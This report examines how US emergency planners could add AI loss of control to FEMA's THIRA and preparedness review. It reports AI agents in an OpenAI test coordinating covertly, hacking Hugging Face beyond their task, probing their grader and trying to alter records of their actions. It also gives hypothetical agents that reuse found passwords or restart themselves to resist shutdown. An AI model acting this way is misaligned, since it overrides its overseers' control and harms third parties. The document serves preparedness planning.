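# Adding AI loss of control to THIRA and the core capabilities framework

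## What THIRA, the preparedness review and AI loss of control are

The Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) is a planning process that US states, territories, large urban areas and tribes complete every three years for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Each government picks the threats and hazards that would strain it most, estimates their effects on its people and services, and sets targets for what it should be able to do about them. In the yearly Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR), the same government compares what it can do now with its THIRA targets and reports the shortfall. FEMA calls each participating government a "community", whether it is a small tribe or a state the size of Texas.

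The State of Alaska's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment* page lists earthquakes, floods and human-caused incidents as typical entries. AI loss of control is a newer candidate for the list. It occurs when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, which keeps acting against the direction of the people responsible for it. Neither FEMA nor any community appears to have published an assessment that works through this hazard. Anyone who wants to add it has to reason from FEMA's general text, which FEMA wrote with other emergencies in mind. Any match between the hazard and a particular FEMA capability is therefore an analyst's interpretation and carries no official weight.

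Both assessments follow the steps in the third edition of FEMA's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201* (CPG 201), published in May 2018.

### The Goal and its 32 capabilities

Both assessments depend on a federal document, the *National Preparedness Goal* (2015), now in its second edition with minor administrative edits that FEMA made in March 2025. The goal is a secure and resilient nation that can cope with "the threats and hazards that pose the greatest risk". The document also describes what the nation must be able to do to reach that goal, in five groups called mission areas.

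Prevention means stopping an imminent or actual act of terrorism. Protection means guarding people, assets, systems and networks against the greatest threats. Mitigation means working in advance so that future disasters kill fewer people and destroy less. Response means saving lives, protecting property and meeting basic needs in the hours and days after an incident. Recovery means the slower work of restoring infrastructure, housing, the economy, health services and the rest of community life.

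Prevention deals only with terrorist threats that are imminent or under way, including follow-on attacks, while the other four mission areas are designed for all hazards. As the Goal defines it, Prevention therefore excludes an AI system that has escaped its operators' control without a terrorist's involvement, even if stopping it is urgent.

The mission areas contain 32 core capabilities, each an activity that the nation must be able to perform. FEMA's *Mission Areas and Core Capabilities* defines each one in a sentence or two. Some belong to several mission areas, so the table below groups them by mission area or areas and counts each one once.

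| Mission area | Core capabilities |
|---|---|
| All five | Planning; Public Information and Warning; Operational Coordination |
| Prevention only | Forensics and Attribution |
| Prevention and Protection | Intelligence and Information Sharing; Interdiction and Disruption; Screening, Search, and Detection |
| Protection only | Access Control and Identity Verification; Cybersecurity; Physical Protective Measures; Risk Management for Protection Programs and Activities; Supply Chain Integrity and Security |
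| Mitigation only | Community Resilience; Long-term Vulnerability Reduction; Risk and Disaster Resilience Assessment; Threats and Hazards Identification |
| Response only | Situational Assessment; Operational Communications; Critical Transportation; Logistics and Supply Chain Management; On-scene Security, Protection, and Law Enforcement; Fire Management and Suppression; Mass Search and Rescue Operations; Public Health, Healthcare, and Emergency Medical Services; Mass Care Services; Fatality Management Services; Environmental Response/Health and Safety |
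| Response and Recovery | Infrastructure Systems |
| Recovery only | Economic Recovery; Health and Social Services; Housing; Natural and Cultural Resources |

Some capabilities are broader than their names suggest. Mass Care Services, for example, covers food, water, shelter, temporary housing and reuniting families. Cybersecurity includes restoring electronic systems as well as protecting them. It is listed only under Protection, although the Goal directs planners to build cyber preparedness into capabilities in every mission area.

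A core capability describes an activity without assigning it to anyone. The Goal states that the capabilities are not exclusive to any one government or organization and need the combined effort of what emergency managers call the whole community: households, businesses, charities and every level of government. This causes little trouble for a flood, since people know roughly what the fire service and the Red Cross do, but it's a bigger problem for a hazard that has no usual responders.

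The list also reflects the hazards chosen as its basis. The Goal draws on a federal study, the Strategic National Risk Assessment, whose key findings cover natural disasters, pandemics, industrial accidents, terrorism and cyber-attacks, but not AI. For Response and Recovery, it also uses an imagined series of cascading incidents severe enough to stress the whole country, built from a large earthquake, a major hurricane and an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. All three damage particular places, which helps explain why so much of the Response row concerns transport, fires, rescue and shelter. An AI incident might have no location, or it might cause harm in forty states at once. The Goal does allow for dispersed harm, with pandemics as its example, and it treats cyber-attacks as hazards that can set off others, such as a power grid failure.

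The Goal states that the capabilities "are not static" and are expected to be refined as risks change. FEMA still lists the same 32.

### How the two assessments work

Each of the THIRA's three steps answers a question. Georgia's emergency management agency (GEMA) phrases them roughly this way in its *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment*: what could happen to us, what would it do to us, and what should we therefore be able to do?

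In the first step, the community lists the threats and hazards that concern it. Whether AI loss of control can go on the list depends on the tests in CPG 201.

In the second step, the community gives each hazard a context by writing a scenario with a place, time and size, and estimating its effects. It states most of these effects as standardized impacts, which are fixed phrases with a blank for a number, such as "(#) customers (without power service)". A hypothetical state that lists an ice storm might fill in 40,000. Because every community uses the same phrases, FEMA can compare their answers.

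The third step turns impacts into capability targets, which are measurable statements of what the community plans to be able to do, on what scale and how fast. The invented state might aim to restore power to 40,000 customers within three days of the storm. The targets describe the capabilities planners want the community to have, rather than its current ones.

The SPR does this, also in three steps. First, the community assesses its current capability against each target. If the utilities and state agencies in the ice-storm example could restore power to 25,000 customers in three days, the capability gap would be the remaining 15,000. The community also reports how much of the capability it lost, sustained or built over the past year.

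In the second step, the community explains the gap, and how it intends to close it, across five areas: planning, organization, equipment, training and exercises (POETE). In the ice-storm case, the state might have plenty of repair crews but no agreement for bringing in more from neighboring states, which would be a planning gap. If it had the agreement but too few spare transformers, the gap would be in equipment. In the third step, the community reports how its federal grants and other funding affected the capability.

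Communities supply the figures. The State of Alaska collects them by surveying its local jurisdictions and uses the gaps it finds to set grant priorities. The method suits hazards that local officials have lived through. A borough that has cleared snow after many storms can estimate its snow-clearing capacity quite well. It would have much less to go on if the survey asked about an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts on computers or other systems to pursue a task with little step-by-step direction.

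The Hawai‘i Office of Homeland Security's *THIRA and SPR Completion Process and Timeline* (2025) describes a schedule that runs the full calendar year. Staff spend January and February learning the method and the Unified Reporting Tool, FEMA's online form. In March they review the previous year's data. In March and April they meet subject-matter experts and local officials to discuss threats and hazards, and decide whether the state needs new scenarios. They check FEMA's requirements for the year in April and the updated tool in May. From June to August they run working groups and surveys on current capability. In September and October they get stakeholders to agree to the numbers. They begin entering data by November at the latest, and everything is due on December 31.

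Other communities schedule the year differently, but they would find it hard to change the order of the steps. On Hawaii's schedule, early spring is the time to propose a new hazard. By summer, staff are collecting data to compare with the targets, and those targets would not be based on any scenario for a hazard proposed that late.

A THIRA identifies the scenarios that would most challenge a community, whatever their cause, and estimates how much capability the community would need to cope with them. People often confuse it with the hazard assessment in a mitigation plan, which covers an area's hazards, mainly natural ones, and which planners use to choose long-term projects that will reduce future damage, such as raising houses or widening culverts.

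### Who files, and why

The legal basis is the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, which Congress passed after the failed response to Hurricane Katrina and amended in 2007. It requires an annual State Preparedness Report from the 56 states and territories. The SPR now serves as that report, and urban areas and tribes also file it if they receive preparedness grants from the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department. According to FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register, the law requires the report to cover current capability levels, target levels, the extent to which targets are unmet, an estimate of the spending needed to meet preparedness priorities, and how far the previous year's federal money helped. By this summary, the law doesn't prescribe which hazards a community must consider.

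FEMA published the notice on February 11, 2026, proposing to extend the collection "without change" and inviting comments for 60 days. It estimated that 256 respondents a year would spend 88,779 hours on the work, or about 347 hours each, which is nearly nine weeks for one full-time employee. It also estimated that the collection would cost respondents $5.6 million a year, plus $18.6 million for operations and maintenance, and cost the federal government $2.4 million. FEMA proposed no new forms or fields, so a community that wants to record AI loss of control has to use the same ones it would use for a hurricane.

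Communities have a second reason to file, which is money. Under FEMA's *Preparedness Grants Manual* (2026), issued in July, the assessments are a condition of several grants:

- the State Homeland Security Program, for states and territories
- the Urban Area Security Initiative, for high-risk urban areas
- the Tribal Homeland Security Grant Program
- the Emergency Management Performance Grant Program, which pays for general emergency management in states and territories

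FEMA requires states and urban areas to direct homeland security grants toward national priorities and toward the gaps in their own THIRA and SPR. For each project, the recipient must report whether the money builds a capability or sustains one. THIRA and SPR results also feed the National Preparedness Report, which federal agencies use to identify weaknesses in the country as a whole. A gap in the SPR is therefore one recognized reason for funding, and a hazard left out of the THIRA produces no gap to cite.

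By law, every project funded by the State Homeland Security Program or the Urban Area Security Initiative must support capabilities for dealing with terrorism. FEMA accepts projects that also prepare for other hazards, so a state could justify better network monitoring by arguing that it would detect a terrorist's intrusion as well as a runaway AI agent. A project that addressed only AI loss of control would be much harder to justify. It would fit better under the Emergency Management Performance Grant, whose purpose covers all five mission areas.

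The THIRA schedule also limits what a community can do soon. FEMA requires a THIRA every three years and gives 2022 as the start of a cycle for existing recipients, so the next ones were due in 2025 and will be due in 2028. Two examples from 2025 fit this schedule. Bay Area UASI's *Special Meeting of the Approval Authority* (2025), an agenda for the body that governs the San Francisco region's urban area grant, includes an item for December 11 to present "2025 THIRA for submission to FEMA". The Hawai‘i Office of Homeland Security scheduled THIRA work for that spring, and it explains that communities file both the THIRA and the SPR in the first year of a cycle and only the SPR in the second and third.

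2025 was a THIRA year, and the next one for most communities ends on December 31, 2028. In the SPRs due at the end of 2026 and 2027, communities measure their capability against the 2025 targets. A community that left AI out in 2025 will ordinarily reconsider it in the spring of 2028. New grant recipients, however, start their own three-year cycle. A tribe that is new to the tribal grant must complete both assessments by the end of the year after its award, so its first chance to list the hazard could come well before 2028.

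### What counts as AI loss of control

The definition of AI loss of control most directly relevant to emergency planners comes from RAND, a nonprofit research institute. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

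"General-purpose" limits the hazard to systems that can do many kinds of task, such as a language model that writes code, answers letters and operates other programs. Software that only regulates the pressure in a gas main is outside the definition, even if it goes badly wrong. "Autonomous" means the system acts without a person approving each step. An AI agent with access to a company's servers fits this description, while a chatbot that can only return text to one reader barely does.

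Oversight is the ability of the responsible people to see what the system is doing, correct it and stop it. Those people may be the developer that trained the model, the company that runs it or the customer that set it a task. Oversight can fail because nobody notices what the system is doing, or because somebody notices but can't stop it. The difference should matter to an emergency manager because better detection would help with the first failure, while the second calls for some means of containment, and a state may well have neither.

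The weak point of the definition is "adequately," which leaves open how much failure is enough. An agent that ignores one instruction and obeys the next has escaped control in some small sense, but no one would treat that as an emergency. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues reported that there was no common framework among governments for analyzing these risks, no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Their first recommendation for detecting the threat was that governments, developers and others agree on a shared definition. A community writing its own THIRA entry can use RAND's wording, but it will have to set the threshold itself.

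The last part of the definition requires harm, so under a strict reading, an agent that escaped control but hurt nobody would not count. That matters a good deal to researchers who study near misses, but little for a THIRA, which assesses harmful scenarios.

Loss of control doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. RAND's warning signs are abilities that would undermine control: deceiving the people in charge, acting to avoid being shut down, and copying itself to other machines without help (autonomous replication). Somani and colleagues think firewalls, malware detection and similar defenses remain essential against such a system but may not be enough. Containment may fail altogether if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

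Loss of control is easy to confuse with two neighboring problems, the first of which is misuse. If a thief directs an AI agent to break into a hospital's payroll system, the agent is doing what its user wants. The thief can call it off, and the authorities can end the crime by finding the thief. In a loss of control, there may be no one who can call the agent off. The person who started it may be an employee who has been trying to shut it down.

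The other is ordinary software failure. A faulty update that freezes the screens at a 911 center could lead to deaths, but the program is not pursuing any task, and the trouble stops once technicians remove the update. An AI agent that deletes a database by mistake but halts when told to also belongs here, because its operators kept control, however serious the error. A useful test is whether the system stops after the responsible people order it to and cut off its access. If it carries on by another route, they have lost control.

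Some incidents will begin as misuse and become loss of control. The thief's agent might keep attacking hospitals after the thief has told it to stop. Responders may not know which kind of incident they are facing, because in the first hours a failed payroll system looks much the same whether a thief, a bad update or a runaway agent caused the failure. The hospital needs the same help with its payroll in all three cases, but the cases differ in who can stop the problem.

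## Deciding whether and how to list the hazard

Under CPG 201, a community can put a hazard on its THIRA list only if it considers the hazard reasonably likely to affect it and the hazard challenges at least one of the 32 core capabilities more than any other hazard would. FEMA makes it optional to include a probability with the entry.

The likelihood test is why Kansas doesn't plan for a tsunami. The challenge test can remove even a hazard that everyone in the state worries about. Suppose a state lists a major earthquake that would put 9,000 people in shelters, and is considering adding tornadoes, the worst of which would put 600 people in shelters. (Both figures are invented.) Tornadoes come every year and the earthquake may not come for a century, but a state that can shelter 9,000 people can shelter 600. If the earthquake would also be worse for rescue, power, hospitals and everything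 else, adding tornadoes wouldn't change any targets, so the state leaves them off the list.

AI loss of control fits these two tests awkwardly because the incidents that make it look likely have been small, and none has strained a state more than an earthquake or a pandemic would.

### The evidence on likelihood

Planners can use a century of gauge readings to judge whether a river will flood, but the record for AI agents is short and mostly dates from 2026.

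The best-documented case began with ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and intended each to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because the software had no usable weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that OpenAI used for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

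The agents could already work out the flags, but they believed the automated grader would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the grader never made that check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data, and collected passwords and keys. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

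Whether this was a loss of control depends on which events one considers. The people in charge failed to notice and understand what the agents were doing. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant that was. They blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt the server, but by July 8 agents had a new message board and another way onto the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, and staff then began stopping the test runs. There is much less sign that they would have been unable to switch the agents off, as METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12.

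OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR reports that no unexplained redaction mattered to its conclusions. The investigators also had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The totals of 1,200 and 700 are best read as estimates. The broad account is hard to doubt, since OpenAI gives the same account even though it is against its own interest.

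The attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's test is an imperfect guide to a state's own risk because the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test and told the agents to hack, and the main model was an internal one with a strong tendency to persist. A county permit office running an AI assistant is in a very different position. But the agents attacked Hugging Face even though it had no part in the test, so a community can be affected by agents without running any itself. OpenAI also expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

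The closest thing to a public-sector case happened in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident unacceptable. For a THIRA, the delay is more worrying than the damage, because a state could already have had an incident like this without knowing it.

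There have been other incidents. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), though misbehavior includes much that falls short of loss of control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

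Planners can't calculate a rate from any of these counts. OpenAI had no obligation to publish so much detail about the July attack, as Platformer pointed out, and a company that publishes 19 cases may just be more open than one that publishes none. Nobody outside the companies knows how many agents were running. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the worst ones to independent investigation. If they did, planners in 2028 would have something closer to a measured rate.

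Emergency managers often ask experts about a hazard when records are thin, and a survey on AI loss of control is now available. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people with national security experience, 87 percent of them current or former US government employees, who were questioned between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. The estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

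The researchers recruited through professional networks and suggestions from earlier participants, and they warn that the survey may overrepresent people who think AI matters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the project. Most of the respondents' government experience was in defense, diplomacy and intelligence, and the survey did not list emergency management as a field of expertise. The survey may also understate concern, because respondents answered without the best evidence. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author says the recent incidents all came after the survey closed. The attack on Hugging Face was already under way on July 11, before the survey closed, but the public didn't learn about it until July 16.

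A state that wants a probability could start from the 33 percent and adjust it. If the risk were the same every year, 33 percent over ten years would mean about 4 percent a year and about 11 percent over a three-year THIRA cycle. Starting from 15 or 75 percent instead gives roughly 5 or 34 percent over three years. The risk over the next three years is probably lower than these figures, since the respondents expect AI to become much more capable in the early 2030s. The question also concerned AI escaping control anywhere. If one such event in ten seriously affected the state, which is a pure guess, the 11 percent would become about 1 percent. With this many assumptions, it seems better to leave the optional figure blank and describe the evidence in words.

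A community can fairly describe the hazard as reasonably likely if it means an agent outside its operators' control getting into a system that residents depend on. Something close to that has happened to a company and to a national health service. The same evidence doesn't show that a statewide blackout is reasonably likely. Even among the survey's respondents, only 26 percent put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10 percent or more. If a community cites the July attack to pass the likelihood test, its scenario should be one that the attack makes believable.

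### The argument that cyber planning is enough

Some security professionals think much of the alarm about these incidents is misplaced. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, an article in the trade publication CyberScoop. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, thinks the hacks deserve serious attention but objects to using them to argue that AI will end up controlling everything. Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, says companies can monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions and detect odd behavior. These controls reduce speed and capability, as security controls always have.

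Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the warning wasn't credible because Amodei hadn't explained how the swarm would break in, keep its hold or evade the police.

The July attack gives this side some support. The agents got in partly by using account credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, a common security failure. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by TechCentral.ie. But the agents also used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and OpenAI's July 5 fix worked for about three days. Well-known controls could have prevented much of this. One of the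 richest AI companies didn't have enough of them in place, and it's hard to see why a state benefits agency would do better.

A hazard can be manageable and still belong in a THIRA. States with effective levees still list floods, for example. So Hartman could be entirely right about monitoring and permissions without changing the result of the likelihood test much. The argument weakens the case for listing loss of control far more on the challenge test. If loss of control is a cyberattack with an unusual origin, and the usual cyber response deals with it, then a serious cyberattack would strain every capability at least as much. The state has almost certainly listed a serious cyberattack already, so it would leave loss of control off the list, as it did with the tornadoes.

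### Capabilities it could strain most

To pass, loss of control must rank first for at least one capability. The table compares it with a state-sponsored cyberattack, a pandemic and an earthquake, which states commonly plan for. FEMA has published no such ranking. The table reflects an analyst's reading of FEMA's capability definitions, and a community with different scenarios could rank the hazards differently.

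| Core capability | Most demanding familiar hazard | Could loss of control demand more? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Search and Rescue Operations; Housing | Earthquake | No, since it destroys few or no buildings |
| Public Health, Healthcare, and Emergency Medical Services; Fatality Management Services | Pandemic | Very unlikely |
| Infrastructure Systems | Earthquake | Only in an extreme scenario |
| Cybersecurity | State-sponsored cyberattack | Possibly, but the case is weak |
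| Access Control and Identity Verification | State-sponsored cyberattack | Possibly, if agents collect valid passwords in bulk |
| Public Information and Warning | Pandemic | Possibly, if officials can't say what is happening |
| Situational Assessment | Earthquake | Plausibly, because the incident has no location |
| Interdiction and Disruption | State-sponsored cyberattack | Plausibly, although FEMA's definition concerns terrorism |
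| Operational Coordination | Pandemic | Plausibly, because nobody clearly leads |

An earthquake can knock down buildings, cut roads and injure thousands of people in an hour, and no believable AI scenario would create nearly as much need for rescue, shelter or housing. But an earthquake's damage is limited to one area, so neighboring states can send help, whereas an AI incident might hit those states on the same day.

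A pandemic also hits everyone at once, and it lasts longer. It would strain capabilities related to hospitals or deaths more than loss of control would. But health departments know they are responsible for dealing with a pandemic, and they have a century of practice and a body of law to help them. A virus also can't study the response plan and look for ways around it. The July agents did something similar when they studied the system that was going to judge them and looked for ways around it, including ways to alter the records of their own actions.

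On Cybersecurity, an assessor will usually have to rank a state-sponsored cyberattack above loss of control. In July, 700 agents attacked one company together and found unknown flaws in days, but a hostile government could use AI agents with the same speed and numbers, along with human staff who intend to do harm. The July agents were looking for clues about a grader, whereas a military unit would attack the water supply. For the same reasons, the assessor will usually have to rank the hostile government higher on power and water under Infrastructure Systems, unless the earthquake already ranks first there.

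Loss of control could be harder to stop than a foreign government's cyberattack once the intrusion has happened. A foreign government can call off its hackers, and may do so under threat of sanctions or retaliation, or because it has what it wanted. With a runaway agent there may be no one to threaten or bargain with, and the company that built it may be as confused as everyone else. During the emergency, responders would need to find out who operates the system, where it is running and who has the authority to cut it off. Those tasks fall under Operational Coordination, and under Interdiction and Disruption if that capability is read broadly.

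The survey respondents saw a similar weakness at the national level. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent named speed of response, 48 percent named legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent named coordination between government and companies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that, in written answers, respondents saw no mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control. These are opinions about the federal government, and a state could have better arrangements, but it would need to show that it does.

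Operational Coordination is harder to claim, though, because FEMA's standard wording for that capability counts the jurisdictions affected and the partner organizations involved, and a pandemic may well have more of both. Imagine a state where a pandemic involves all 60 counties and 300 organizations, while a loss of control involves 12 counties and 40 organizations (again, invented numbers). The AI incident looks smaller, but it might still be harder to coordinate if the state has never dealt with 15 of those 40 organizations, some of them are abroad, and it takes four days to agree on who is in charge. An assessor should make this argument openly in the entry and use the time blank in the target, because a reader who sees only the counts will conclude that the hazard doesn't qualify.

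The hazard passes the challenge test on only one or two capabilities, and only if the scenario includes a period when the people responsible can't stop the system. Without that period, Hartman's argument holds and the state can leave the incident in its cyberattack entry.

### Accident, attack or neither

FEMA sorts threats and hazards into three categories. Natural hazards are acts of nature. Technological hazards are accidents or failures of systems and structures, such as a dam collapse. Human-caused incidents are the intentional actions of an adversary, including cyberattacks, bombings and shootings.

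An AI system acting on its own doesn't fit THIRA's category for accidents or its category for deliberate attacks. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent and marveled that it had all happened autonomously. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Those descriptions suggest an accident, but the agents divided up the work, stole credentials and kept at it for days. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", which leaves open whether it was an attack.

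A community has four ways to handle this, and the choice affects who takes part in the later steps and what they plan for.

The community could list it as a technological hazard. This matches the cause, a failure in a system and its oversight. It also points planners toward the operator, as they would turn to the owner of a leaking tank. That comparison will come naturally, because planners usually use the category for hazardous materials releases. In 2018, half of the states and territories and 40 percent of participating tribes listed them, more than any other technological hazard, according to *LEPC 101*, guidance from the International Association of Fire Chiefs. But a chemical spill spreads by wind and gravity, and planners can model where it will go. Planners who have a leak in mind may write a scenario in which the damage happens once and only cleanup follows. They may also forget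 to invite the security staff and the police. Grant money is also harder to get, because the main homeland security grants have a terrorism requirement.

Listing loss of control as a cyberattack settles whom to invite, because the state's security officers and intelligence analysts already work on that scenario. The label also suits the first days of an incident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and the public learned whose agents were behind it on July 21. For those five days it was, for practical purposes, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker. The drawback is that the two hazards share an entry, so planners will build the targets on whichever scenario is worse, usually an attack by a hostile government. They will plan to identify, prosecute or deter an adversary, but not for an incident caused by a California company that offers to help and whose staff can't explain what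 their own system is doing. The preparedness review would then show no gap for loss of control, because no target would mention it.

A state that uses both categories writes two entries, a technological one for a system that escapes its operators and a cyberattack one for a person who uses or steals a system to do harm. This takes more work because the state must write and defend another scenario, and each entry must pass the challenge test on its own. If the state already has a cyberattack entry, the extra work is smaller, since that entry may need only a paragraph about AI.

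The last option, a new category, is the most logical. FEMA's three categories differ by cause, and none covers a machine pursuing a task against its operators' direction. Lawmakers have begun to treat loss of control as a subject of its own. The term appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *All Governances Papers*, a page from the AI safety research group Apollo Research. Apollo adds that policymakers still lack a shared, usable understanding of what the term means, and a state that made up its own category would run into that problem. The 2018 figure on hazardous materials exists because many communities put the same kind of thing under the same heading. If one state files "autonomous systems" and another "AI emergency", nobody can add up their entries.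 Only FEMA can create a heading that everyone uses, and its 2026 notice proposed none.

Of the four options, using two entries looks best for now. The state would list "AI loss of control" under technological hazards, with a sentence explaining that the system may behave like an attacker, and would keep its cyberattack entry for cases with a human adversary. This keeps the hazard visible under a name that other communities can copy. If two entries are too many, the technological one matters more, because cyberattack will be on the list anyway.

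### Three cases

In a hypothetical case of an agent exceeding its instructions, a state benefits agency assigns an AI agent to clear a backlog of claims. The agent can't open some records that another department holds, so it uses a password it finds in an old email and starts changing them. Staff cancel its access, but it continues through a different account. The technological label fits this case well because the agency's own system has failed. A cyberattack label would send investigators looking for an intruder who doesn't exist. If the agent had stopped when staff canceled its access, there would be no reason for an entry. This case has the best evidence of the three, since the June and July incidents both involved agents that went beyond their tasks.

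If someone steals the files that make up a powerful AI system and uses it against hospitals, the hazard belongs with the cyberattacks, because a person intends the harm and the police can look for them. Matt Tait, a former specialist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argues that the most capable models have no chance of copying themselves out and running in the wild, because they need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist only in data centers. A thief would need a data center too, which suggests a government or a large company. Tait's argument is strong for the biggest models of 2026 but weaker for the smaller and open-source ones that OpenAI expects to catch up. It doesn't apply to models that stay where they are, as OpenAI's did in July while attacking another company over the internet. If the thief lost control of the stolen model, the state would need both its cyberattack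 entry and its technological one, and would switch to the second once arresting the thief no longer ended the attack.

The third case, a model that resists shutdown, is the hardest to categorize. Suppose a company in the state orders its agent to shut down, but the agent has already opened accounts with other hosting providers and restarts itself there. No human adversary is involved, but the system is still working, so it hasn't broken down the way a dam does. The state could count the model as an adversary, since FEMA's definition of the word doesn't rule it out. But the category is called human-caused, and using it would mean taking a position on whether a machine has intentions, which the state doesn't need to do in order to plan. Under the technological label, the state can say that the company's means of stopping its system failed, and then consider who else can stop it.

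The loss-of-control scenario that would strain the state most has the least evidence behind it. There is good evidence that agents exceed their instructions, but that scenario would not strain any capability more than a cyberattack would. The state can combine the two in a single technological hazard entry, in which an agent oversteps an ordinary task and staff cannot stop it for several days, despite trying.

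## Writing the scenario and estimating its impacts

In the second THIRA step, the community turns each threat or hazard on its list into a specific incident and estimates how it would affect residents. Geologists and engineers can supply most of this for an earthquake, but planners who list AI loss of control must invent the incident, decide how severe it is, and justify their figures without a past event to draw on. The example that follows uses an invented state of 6 million people, and all its figures are illustrative.

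### What a context description needs

FEMA calls the written scenario a context description. CPG 201 shows how much detail to include by contrasting a description that does little more than name the hazard with one that also gives its size, place, time and conditions. For an ice storm, "a severe storm hits the state" would be too vague. "Ice brings down power lines in eleven northern counties at 5 p.m. on a January weekday, and the temperature stays below 15°F for four days" would give a utility engineer enough detail to start estimating how many customers would lose power.

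"An AI system escapes human control and disrupts essential services" has as little detail as the first storm scenario. It leaves out whose system escaped, which services failed and for how long. One planner might estimate that it would affect 500 people, and another 5 million.

Time and place are harder to specify for this hazard than for a storm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, an Apollo Research study, that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no clear moment at which people lost it. A planner can start the scenario at an event that leaves a record, such as the operator's order to stop. The place that matters for a THIRA is where residents lose services, even if the AI is running in a data center two thousand miles away.

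The community counts only the consequences inside its own borders. If an AI company in another state loses half its customers, those losses don't belong in the estimate, and if a utility serves both sides of the state line, only customers on the community's side count. This rule stops two states from counting the same household, but no impact figure will show whether neighboring states are in trouble on the same day and unable to send help. The planner can include that in the scenario description as a condition that makes the incident worse.

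The description should leave out how the agents gained access to any system, because the impacts depend on what stops working and many people will read the text. FEMA marks the filings it receives For Official Use Only, but according to FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment*, a community can share its own assessment without restriction. A scenario without attack methods is safe to send to every county.

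### How severe to make it

Two published scales can help with the choice of severity, although neither was designed for a state planner.

Stix and colleagues sorted scenarios into three degrees by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Deviation covers limited harm that people can stop easily, as when an AI coding system wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, with human extinction as the main example.

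Only the Bounded degree suits a state scenario, because a state can't plan a response to extinction and doesn't need a THIRA entry for a deleted database. The Bounded degree is very wide. Stix and colleagues include in it a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI locks administrators out of infrastructure systems while hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. A state scenario could follow the same outline on a much smaller scale.

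A local THIRA scenario for AI loss of control would have to be much smaller than the published ones. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit some definition of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, so none of the 12 is a suitable model for a planner working at the scale of a few counties.

The other scale comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposed warning levels based on seven signs of trouble, including deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources without permission. In shortened form, the levels are:

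| Level | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in one system |
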